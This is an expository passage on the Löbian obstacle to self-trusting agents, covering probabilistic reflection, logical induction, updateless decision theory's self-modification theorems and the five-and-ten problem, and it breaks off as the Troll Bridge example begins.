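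In the two-register example, A1 couldn't rule out that A0 would write 3 and 5, because it couldn't prove that T is consistent. Some of Willard's theories could help, because they prove that no simple sentence has both a proof and a disproof. T has a disproof of 3 × 5 = 12, so A1 can rule out that setting, and it can do the same for any other particular wrong setting. To rule out all wrong settings at once, A1 would have to prove that each has a disproof in T. The codes of those disproofs can be far larger than the numbers in the registers, so in general A1 can't prove that they exist.

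Even these theories cannot prove the full soundness schema. Halbach's argument for this uses only D1 and a sentence γ for which T proves γ ↔ ¬□γ.

1. □γ → ¬γ, from the definition of γ.
2. □γ → γ, from the soundness schema.
3. ¬□γ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. γ, from line 3 and the definition of γ.
5. □γ, from line 4 by D1, which contradicts line 3.

Willard's theories have sentences like γ and satisfy D1, so if they are consistent, they can't prove every entry of their own schema. They might still prove enough entries for some limited set of actions. But an agent that used one would be bad at verifying ordinary software. For example, it couldn't prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always produces an answer.

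Sergei Artemov changes what counts as proving PA's consistency, without changing PA itself. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he argues that PA's consistency is a series of claims, one for each finite sequence of formulas, stating that the sequence is not a proof of 0 = 1. He argues that proving a series of claims requires a method for proving each one and a proof that the method always works. PA can provide both. Although PA can't define truth for all arithmetical sentences, it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Each proof stays below some level, so PA can prove that every line of the proof is true and that none of them is 0 = 1.

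Artemov considers the usual consistency sentence a stronger claim, because in unintended interpretations it also covers infinite elements that correspond to no real proof. His account of what mathematicians mean by consistency is reasonable. But A1 needs the general sentence, because it must decide whether to build A0 before there are any proofs to examine. Artemov's method would let A1 vouch for each proof as it arrived, which A1 could already do by checking the proof.

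Artemov's method also works for PA with the axiom □⊥. For each particular sequence, that theory can prove that the sequence isn't a proof of 0 = 1, and it can prove that it can always do so. But it also proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1. An agent could therefore have an Artemov-style proof of its theory's consistency and still believe the theory is inconsistent.

### Beliefs held outside the logic

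*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum post by Morgan, argues that the agent shouldn't try to prove soundness. Soundness depends on what a theory's symbols refer to, and the theory doesn't determine this. A chess program whose rules omit castling may reason flawlessly from them and still reach false conclusions about a real game. Morgan compares the problem to Hume's problem of induction, the difficulty of using logic alone to justify our expectation that the future will resemble the past.

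On this view, every agent that acts on its reasoning already believes, outside its logic, that the reasoning is sound. That belief also applies to proofs in the same logic from any other source. Morgan concludes that this "immediately dissolves" the obstacle.

Demski replied in the comments that the belief and the original logic L together make a larger logic, L′. An agent with L′ can trust agents that use only L, but not agents that also have the belief about L, so it can't trust itself. This repeats the step from T to T+1. The belief could instead cover all of L′, including itself, but adding that as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent.

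Morgan answered that A0 doesn't need the belief. If A0 acts only on proofs in L, then A1 needs to believe only that L is sound, and A0 can have any other beliefs or none. Morgan later proposed that both agents have L′ but accept only proofs in L. Demski asked how the belief would then affect what A1 does. If A1 may use it when deciding what to build, A1 acts on more than L and its successor acts on less than A1 does, so the chain of trusted successors still ends. If A1 may act only on proofs in L, the belief makes no difference and A1 can't approve A0.

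Morgan and Demski also disagreed about what trust is. Morgan thought that any definition on which an agent doesn't trust itself must be wrong. For Demski, trusting an agent meant being willing to rely on it for important tasks, and the agents in the 2013 paper aren't willing to do that, whatever we call it. Demski later regretted insisting on this definition, since the paper states only that Löb's theorem seems to present an obstacle. But the question about A1's decisions still needs an answer, and Morgan, who accepted the paper's mathematics, never described an agent that would decide differently.

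Morgan suggested that such an agent might start out less than certain of soundness, test its conclusions against what happens, and revise either its logic or its view of what the symbols refer to when a conclusion fails. An agent that had seen a million of T's conclusions hold up would have some evidence that T is sound. A1 can't use that evidence, however much there is, because it acts only on proofs.

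## Can an agent trust its own future probabilities?

An agent that acts on probabilities could use such evidence and build A0 to fill in the two registers once it was confident enough that T is consistent. But it would also have to judge how far to rely on its successor's probabilities, or on its own later ones. These probabilities come from reasoning like its own, so Löb's theorem might seem likely to cause the same problem.

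### Why Löb's theorem doesn't carry over

Stuart Armstrong observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities. The probabilistic version concerns a system that assigns probabilities to sentences and can prove things about its own assignments. It replaces "φ is provable" with "φ has a probability of at least 90%", so the theorem would be that if the system proves "if φ has a probability of at least 90%, then φ", it also proves φ.

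This is false when φ is 0 = 1. The system proves that 0 ≠ 1, and can prove that it gives this a probability very close to 1. It can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 90%. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the premise is false. But a consistent system doesn't prove 0 = 1.

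The same argument doesn't work for proofs. T proves that 0 ≠ 1, but it can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in T, because it can't rule out that it proves both. The argument works for probabilities because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so they can't both be close to 1.

Armstrong also found where Löb's proof fails for probabilities. By D3, if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. The probabilistic version is slightly weaker. If φ has a probability of 90%, the system can be nearly certain only that the probability is above a slightly lower number, such as 89.9%. The self-referring sentence L is equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 90%, then φ". Because of this gap, the argument shows only that φ follows if L has a probability slightly higher than 90%. That isn't enough to establish L, so the proof stops before line 11.

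### A language that contains its own probabilities

Armstrong was examining a system that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had described a month earlier in a draft of *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They started from Tarski's result that a language can't define truth for its own sentences. One common response is to count some sentences as neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their objection that many harmless sentences then have no truth value either, and the language can't express which ones. Christiano and his co-authors instead gave every sentence a probability.

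Let P(φ) be the probability of φ. P is coherent if we can give weights to the models of T, the interpretations that fit its axioms, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Theorems then have probability 1 and contradictions 0. The language also needs a symbol, p, to express claims about P, but coherence doesn't ensure that p matches P. For example, a coherent P could assign probability 1 both to φ and to the claim that p(φ) is not 1.

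The obvious way to connect the two is to require, for all fractions a and b, that

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < p(φ) < b) = 1.

The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that no P meets this requirement. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "p(G) < 1". If P(G) < 1, then by the requirement P assigns probability 1 to "p(G) < 1", which is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "p(G) < 1", and reading the requirement from right to left gives P(G) < 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

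The paper's reflection principle keeps only the direction from left to right:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < p(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, let W be a sentence equivalent to "p(W) < 0.3", meaning that you assign W a probability below 30%.

- If P(W) < 0.3, then P is certain that p(W) < 0.3. That makes it certain of W, so P(W) = 1, which is a contradiction.
- If P(W) > 0.3, then P is certain that p(W) > 0.3. That makes it certain that W is false, so P(W) = 0, which is again a contradiction.

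So P(W) is exactly 0.3. The principle then requires P to assign probability 1 to p(W) being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it doesn't settle whether p(W) is below 0.3. P assigns a 30% chance to it being slightly below. Anyone who knows that P(W) is exactly 0.3 can see that W is false, but P can't represent its own value that precisely. A probability symbol can still be right to within any margin you like, even though Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate that is exactly right about truth.

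### Why such probabilities exist

An assignment Q describes a coherent assignment P if Q is coherent and gives probability 1 to every true statement about P of the form a < p(φ) < b. Such a Q always exists, because we can take a model of T and let the symbol p stand for P in it. But Q may give probability 1 to false statements about its own probabilities. The reflection principle requires a P that describes itself.

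Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to show that games have equilibria, guarantees that some probability assignment describes itself. One of the theorem's conditions is that any mixture of two assignments that describe P also describes P. This holds because if both assignments give a statement probability 1, so does the mixture. Reflective oracles, which let equally powerful agents reason about each other, rely on the same theorem.

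Another condition is why the intervals exclude their endpoints. If Q1 describes P1, Q2 describes P2 and so on, and the two sequences approach limits Q and P, then Q must describe P. If P(φ) is strictly between a and b, then P1(φ), P2(φ) and so on eventually are too. The later Qs therefore assign probability 1 to p(φ) being between a and b, and so does their limit. If the intervals included their endpoints, P1(φ), P2(φ) and so on could approach 0.3 from below without reaching it. Q would then have to assign probability 1 to p(φ) being at least 0.3, even though none of Q1, Q2 and so on would have to.

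### What this leaves unsolved

The proof shows that P exists but doesn't give a way to calculate it. No program can calculate P, because such a program could separate the sentences that T proves from those it refutes, which is known to be impossible.

P also can't assign probability 1 to the reflection principle in general. Suppose it did, and also assigned probability 1 to p being coherent. We showed above, using the left-to-right direction, that P(G) must be 1. By the same argument applied to p, P would assign probability 1 to the statement p(G) = 1. But G is equivalent to p(G) < 1, so P would assign probability 1 to both G and its negation, which is impossible. A forum post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, strengthens this result by showing that P can't assign any positive probability to the claim that p is coherent and obeys the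 principle.

G also shows that P is in a way wrong about numbers. P assigns probability 1 to p(G) being less than 1, but also to its being greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. All of these can be true together only in a model where p(G) is below 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, and such a model contains extra infinite elements. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* states that, in general, P gives all its weight to models of this kind. This fits Fallenstein and Soares's report that the system has almost the same problem as the agents that wait forever to press a button. In these models, an agent may press the button at an infinite time, which never comes.

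Yudkowsky announced the paper in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* and wrote that it didn't yet resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a computable version and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent can use it. The paper contains no theorem about successors. Armstrong was more optimistic and thought that such an agent could trust its copies, but he agreed that finding a computable P was not trivial.

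### A market in mathematical claims

P is already certain of every theorem, but real reasoners have to work them out. Few people know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although the axioms of arithmetic determine the answer. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, the axioms imply that it is, so anyone certain of the axioms would have to be certain of the digit.

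*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner whose probabilities improve over time. The paper treats the probability of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), as the price at which anyone can buy or sell a share in φ that day. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow prover publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

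A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders to try to profit from mispriced shares. It must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices.

On any day, the theorems published so far rule out some ways of assigning true and false to sentences. Each remaining way gives a possible value for a trader's holdings. A trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed loss. Suppose a share of 1 + 1 = 2 always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. Until the prover publishes the theorem, the trader might lose everything it has spent. After that, it gains 50 cents a day.

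A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists by constructing it. Their algorithm simulates more traders each day, holds each to a budget, and combines them into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true, so the trader's total gain never exceeds one dollar.

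Such prices exist because the orders are continuous. Suppose a sentence is equivalent to "my price today is below 30 cents". A trader that bought the share at any price below 30 cents and sold it at any other price would profit whatever the price was. But if the trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells. With one such sentence for each day, the prices approach 30 cents so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 30 cents the price will fall on. This is very close to P's answer about W, but an inductor can calculate it.

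### What an inductor believes about its theory

Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem a day, with proofs so long that the prover falls further and further behind. The inductor's price for the day's theorem still approaches $1. If the price kept dropping below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share and wait for the proof, earning more than a cent each time.

This applies to statements about consistency. Let the sentence for day n be "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with 10ⁿ or fewer symbols". If T is consistent, all of these sentences are theorems, so the inductor becomes nearly certain of them long before anyone could finish checking the possible proofs. The same holds if 10ⁿ is replaced by any other computable function. An inductor based on PA also comes to trust ZFC in this way, if ZFC is consistent.

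But the inductor never becomes certain of the general sentence "T is consistent". T can neither prove nor refute this sentence, so the inductor's probability for it approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, which need not be high.

In the two-register example, whether A0 is worth building depends largely on whether it has a deadline. If it does, it can examine only proofs up to some length, and an inductor that has run for long enough will assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that none of them proves 3 × 5 = 12. If A0 can search forever, the inductor must assign a probability of about 98% to T's consistency before building A0 is worthwhile, and it may never reach that probability.

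### The self-trust theorem

An inductor's later prices are the output of a program, so the inductor can have beliefs about them too. For each day n, choose a sentence φₙ, a probability rₙ and a later day m. If simple enough rules make these choices, then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > rₙ)] ≳ rₙ × Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > rₙ)].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Eₙ is the expected value according to the inductor's beliefs on day n.
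- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > rₙ) is 1 if the price on day m is clearly above rₙ, 0 if it isn't above rₙ, and in between if it is only just above.
- ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to 0 as n grows.

Dividing both sides by the expected value on the right gives a rough reading in words: "If I am going to give φ a probability above r, then φ has a probability of at least r." Suppose an inductor thinks φ unlikely today. Asked how probable φ would be if the inductor were later to become more than 95% confident of it, the inductor will still answer at least 95%, apart from the shrinking error. (The theorem says little if the inductor thinks it ever less likely that it will become so confident, since both sides then shrink to 0.)

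A1 had to infer "b is safe" from "A0 will have proved that b is safe". The theorem allows a similar inference, from expected future confidence to present confidence, without requiring the inductor's theory to become weaker each time.

The gradual change in Ind is needed because of sentences like W. Let φ be equivalent to "the price of φ on day m will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, φ is false. An inductor that conditions on this should give φ a probability near 0, and it does, although its later self will be giving φ 50% or more. With a sharp cut-off, the theorem would require the inductor to defer to its later self even here, and would be false. If the inductor conditions only on the later price being extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of about 50%.

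### No guarantee for today

The theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit, because the definition of a logical inductor only rules out unlimited profits. A trader can make only a limited profit in a million days, so someone could replace the first million days of prices with any numbers and the result would still be a logical inductor. On those days, the inductor might have no reasonable view of its future beliefs.

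The theorem therefore gives no bound on how far off an agent's trust in its later self may be today. It also applies to sequences of sentences, not to a single sentence on a single day. If the agent has to decide this afternoon whether to hand over control, it can't use the theorem to get from "I will be 95% confident that this is safe" to being 95% confident now. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how quickly the errors shrink are poor, and call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

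An inductor also only assigns probabilities and doesn't choose acts, so using it to choose between successors requires further results about agents that maximise expected utility. Relying on probabilities also brings back the risk that small chances of error add up over many modifications, which is why Yudkowsky insisted on proof.

### Should people trust their future opinions?

Philosophers had been arguing about a similar principle for people since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed what he called Reflection. Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* gives the formula. With "credence" meaning the probability a person assigns, it amounts to

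P(H | my later credence in H will be r) = r,

whenever you think it possible that your later credence will be r. As Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection*, it follows that your credence in a claim should roughly equal the credence you expect to have in future. Logical inductors come to satisfy this in the long run, since the price of φₙ on day n and its expected price on day m move ever closer together.

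Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that people who violate it can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose you are 50% confident of rain on Saturday but certain that tomorrow you will be only 25% confident. Today a bookmaker sells you a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains on Saturday. Tomorrow the bookmaker buys it back for 25 cents, so you lose 25 cents whether or not it rains. The traders in a logical inductor's market search for similar opportunities, but with limited computing time.

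Most philosophers nevertheless find the principle implausible, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, because it has convincing counterexamples. Suppose you know that after several drinks tonight you will be 99% confident that you can drive home safely. That is no reason to be 99% confident now, because your judgement will be worse then. Or suppose you are certain of what you had for lunch today, but know that in a year you will have forgotten. You shouldn't become less certain now, because your later self will have less information. Another counterexample is a case where you know that the evidence you are about to see will be misleading.

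A bookmaker could still make money from the drinker by trading before and after the drinks. But the loss comes from the drinker's later confidence and doesn't show that the sober opinion was unreasonable. Briggs explains that this worries philosophers because a similar argument supports conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. If a guaranteed loss doesn't prove that the sober drinker is irrational, it may not prove that someone who violates conditionalization is irrational either.

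Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew the sirens' song would cloud his judgement and had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Other philosophers have tried to cover such cases without giving up the principle. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps the original version for learning and other changes for the better, and adds a backward-looking version for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

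It isn't always obvious which kind of change has taken place. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then make her forget that waking and wake her again on Tuesday. Adam Elga argued that when she wakes on Monday she should give heads a probability of 1/3. On Sunday she gives it 1/2, knowing that she will soon give it 1/3, so Elga concluded that the case is a counterexample to Reflection. Monton (2002) defends Reflection by building on van Fraassen's treatment of forgetting.

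Logical inductors largely avoid these exceptions by definition. The prover never withdraws a theorem, so an inductor never has fewer theorems available than it had the day before. Its prices always come from the same algorithm, and nothing interferes with it. An agent considering rewriting its own program can't assume any of this. The new version might reason better, or it might have lost information or be as overconfident as the drinker, and the agent has to work out which before deferring to it.

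## When does an expected-utility maximiser have no reason to rewrite itself?

An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to rewrite its later self if it expects leaving it alone to turn out at least as well as any change it could make. It doesn't need proof that its later self is safe. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport define trust in the same terms, so that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They offer several theorems, which they call sketches, about when an agent trusts its later self in this sense.

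### Policies and self-modification

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, where an observation includes anything the agent remembers. A self-modifying action changes the policy by forcing a particular response to some other observation. For example, a robot might resolder its own circuits so that it will turn left at a junction where it would have turned right.

Each self-modifying action has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. The robot could merely pretend to use the soldering iron. To find a policy's effective policy, replace each self-modifying action with the pretence, write the choices it would have forced directly into the plan, and repeat until no self-modifications remain. The effective policy behaves just like the original, but the agent never changes itself. (Demski and the co-authors assume that this process always ends in a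 single result, which rules out modifications that undo each other forever.)

### Updateless agents

The agents in the theorems follow updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An ordinary maximiser revises its probabilities when it learns something and then picks the best action, whereas an updateless agent picks the action it would have committed to before it learned anything.

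An ordinary expected-utility maximiser has a reason to rewrite itself in a problem known as counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. But once an ordinary maximiser sees heads, it would only lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. It therefore does better if, before the toss, it rewrites itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays after heads, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

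Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, considers one observation o at a time. It picks the action a with the highest value of

E(u | π\*(o) = a),

where u is utility and π\* is the agent's own policy. This is the utility the agent expects if it does a on observing o, according to the probabilities it had before observing anything.

Dai noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise, and it knows this throughout. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that its other press is green, it expects $2 from pressing green and $4 from pressing red. So it presses red, and if it reasons the same way about the other press, it gets $5 instead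 of $10.

In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, which picks the whole policy π that maximises E(u | π\* = π). Here that policy is green both times.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only one assumption, policy fairness, which requires two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. An agent's expected utility may depend on what it does, but not on how it is built. A fair world can punish agents for walking east, because they can walk somewhere else, but not for being written in C++. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since agents would have a reason to rewrite themselves in a world that rewarded them for it.

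Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy, which contains no self-modifications. Fairness implies that the two have the same expected utility. So no self-modifying policy can be better than every policy that leaves the agent unchanged.

Demski and co-authors find this theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 works out its response to every possible observation in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. This violates the Vingean principle, which requires an agent to trust its successor without predicting the successor's particular actions. It is also unrealistic, since a chess program built this way would have to choose its reply to every possible position before the first move.

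### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 makes each decision when it comes up, but it may have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose the agent in the button game can rewire itself at the first press so that its second press will be green. Pressing green and rewiring is worth $10, while the best it can expect without rewiring is $4, so it rewires itself.

The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, must be at least as good as what the agent actually does. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice, but each green press looks worse than a red one.

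Suppose that fairness and policy coordination both hold, and the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action. By fairness, its effective policy is just as good overall. By policy coordination, the harmless action that the effective policy takes at that point is then at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the supposition. The proof is valid, but the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it considers its own decisions good.

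The main theorem relies on the agent's knowledge of how it makes decisions. It has five assumptions, which concern an action now and a choice that the agent will face later:

- Limited self-modification: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification. An agent that replaces its whole program violates this.
- Fine-grained fairness: modifying a later choice is worth the same as pretending to modify it when the agent was going to make that choice anyway. This fails if the soldering iron might slip and damage something else.
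- Faith in joint argmax: "argmax" means the option with the highest value. Among all pairs of an action now and an action later, one pair is best. The agent must expect at least as much from "my later action will be whichever one belongs to the best pair" as from that specific action. This fails if the agent can see that pressing green twice is worth $10, but thinks there is a 10% chance that its own comparison of the pairs will come out in favour of red.
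- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. This fails in the button game, where red looks best on its own.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will later follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which action this will lead to. This fails if it expects to be drunk.

The proof compares modifying the later choice with leaving it alone.

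1. By fine-grained fairness, the modification is worth the same as a harmless action now together with the later action it would have forced.
2. These two actions form a pair, so they are worth no more than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best harmless action now, given that the later action is whichever one belongs to the best pair.
4. By action coordination, that later action is the one that looks best on its own.
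5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is going to take that action anyway, so the condition in step 3 makes no difference.

The modification is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged.

This agent doesn't have to know what it will do later, so the theorem comes much closer to satisfying the Vingean principle. But faith in joint argmax still requires the agent to know how good its later action will be. Demski and co-authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the principle. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities. The system that Christiano and others described in 2013 could supply these, but no program can compute it.

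Limited self-modification is also a severe restriction. Demski and co-authors expect they can loosen it considerably, though perhaps not completely for agents that learn from experience. If a change is permanent, the agent never finishes seeing its consequences.

The theorems show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. It may be indifferent, in which case how it breaks ties determines whether it modifies itself.

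### Agents that are still calculating

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it calculates. It has computable beliefs about its own later beliefs. But logical inductors are hard to combine with updateless decision theory (UDT), because an updateless agent acts on its earliest probabilities, and an inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything.

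Demski and co-authors want such an agent to act as if it had learned from its calculations whenever that is to its advantage. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased by an unknown amount and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them as evidence, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. It isn't clear how to extend this to calculations, partly because it isn't clear what would count as an observation.

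Sam Eisenstat proved a more limited theorem about agents that use logical inductors. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) describes this theorem as a starting point for better ones. In his model, the agent takes one of two actions each day, and a known function gives the utility of every infinite sequence of actions. Later actions affect the utility less and less. The agent picks the action that, according to the inductor, has the higher expected utility.

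Now suppose the agent could let some other program choose its actions for the next k days. The theorem covers any fixed k and any efficient program that chooses without looking at its surroundings or the inductor's prices. In the long run, the agent comes to expect at least as much from its own choices as from the program's. (Since the stakes shrink every day, the theorem magnifies them to keep the comparison meaningful.)

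The proof assumes that the agent expects the same from "whatever I do" as from the particular action it will take, even if up to k of its recent actions had been different. From this it shows that the agent trusts itself for one day, then two, and so on up to k days.

The proof breaks down in several places if we generalise the theorem. It replaces "whatever the program does" with a list of particular actions, so the agent must work out those actions in advance. The agent can't do this for a program that responds to the inductor's future prices, or one that needs as much computing power as the agent itself. The theorem therefore avoids the difficulty that the Vingean principle is about.

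The number of days also has to stay fixed. Each extra day adds more approximate equalities to the proof. The error in each shrinks to 0, but if the number of days keeps growing, the newest errors may always be large. For a similar reason, a swimmer who could reach a distant island by swimming on might stay ashore. The swimmer might give up at any point, and even a small doubt about each stretch makes the whole trip look too dangerous.

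Another weakness is that an inductor learns the results of its usual actions but has little evidence about actions it has never tried. Rewriting its own program is likely to be one of those untried actions.

A follow-up post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, has the agent look only one step ahead, and gives examples of how the post's assumptions can fail. In one, the agent plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor, and scores 1 if it picks the side the predictor didn't predict. Suppose the agent evaluates each side by imagining that it had picked that side while the prediction stayed the same. It comes to expect 1/2 from heads and 1/2 from tails, but 0 from "whichever I pick", because the predictor always wins. It then has a reason to hand the choice to some other program.

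In the other example, the agent gets a reward for performing a hamster dance but isn't sure of the steps. Another program contains them. The world is fair, since the reward depends only on the movements, but the agent still has a reason to turn itself into the other program. It has no such reason if it can calculate the program's next step and copy it.

### Work since the 2025 paper

The main theorem treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work as intended. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), his second paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead allows every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a robot that crosses a road also risks changing its circuits. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement. It grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that separate instances of a UDT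 agent might communicate, and its first proof sketch was wrong, according to the working notes in abramdemski (2025).

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken the assumption of faith in joint argmax. It allows the assumption to fail by some amount ε and shows that modifying a later choice then gains at most ε over leaving it alone. It then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns what each pair of actions is worth. The error, averaged over all the rounds, shrinks to 0. The manuscript is unsigned and undated and names no journal or conference, so readers can judge it only by its proofs.

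Coordination still needs an extra condition. One option is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in the other, and that the payoffs meet some conditions. Another is for the agent to commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. In the button game, it would eventually learn that choosing green in both situations pays $10.

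According to the manuscript itself, exploration doesn't help an agent that faces a decision only once, and an average guarantees nothing about any particular round. A more basic problem is that the learning agent picks both actions of a pair together in each round, much like UDT 1.1, so the result doesn't really explain how an agent could trust a decision it leaves for later.

Demski has given up on the proof-based approach to successors. Demski's reason, given in a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, is that results about probabilities can be strong enough, with solutions that look much less suspicious than those for proof-based agents. Demski also considers expected utility a better model of agency, and would rather prove that a whole system has some safety property than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation.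 According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, the next step is to ask when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI.

### Five dollars or ten

All these theorems compare what an agent expects if it modifies itself with what it expects if it doesn't. But the agent will do only one of these, and it may be able to work out which. If it is certain that it won't take action a, the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given a divides 0 by 0. The theorems don't rule out the agent using a wrong belief in place of this undefined probability. For example, an agent that wrongly expected every change to end in disaster would also have no reason to rewrite itself.

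Löb's theorem makes this worse. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code and its world's. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

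The agent may not take the $10, although it seems obvious that it will. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0", and let T be the theory in which the agent looks for proofs. The following argument works inside T.

1. Suppose T proves S.
2. Then the agent finds a proof that the $5 is worth more, so it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
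4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because an implication with a false premise is true.
5. So S is true.

T therefore proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5.

Nothing in this reasoning is false. T may be sound, and S is true, but only because the agent acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake. Experience doesn't either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never learns what it is worth.

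A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that a simpler version of the agent, which looks only for a proof of S, has been programmed to look for one arbitrary sentence. Demski and Garrabrant's agent considers other payoffs too, but they admit they cheated slightly by making the $5 the response to a proof and the $10 the default. An agent could instead act on the first proof it finds that one note is better than the other, but its choice would then depend on the order of its search. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* argues that such an agent would probably find the genuine proof first in a simple world, but would be more likely to find a spurious one first as the world gets more complicated.

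Probabilities alone don't solve the problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how a trader in an inductor's market can produce the same effect. The trader bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10. This lowers the utility the agent expects from taking the $10, so it takes the $5. The bet applies only if the agent takes the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat it the next day.

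The standard remedy for proof-based agents is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. If T proved S, it could also prove that the agent would take the $5 and leave the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10. T could verify this too, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove S. The corresponding remedy for a learning agent is to explore, occasionally taking each action at random to get some evidence about it.

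### The troll under the bridge

Both remedies have a weakness that Eisenstat discovered and Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as reasoning in an inconsistent theory. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and not crossing 0.

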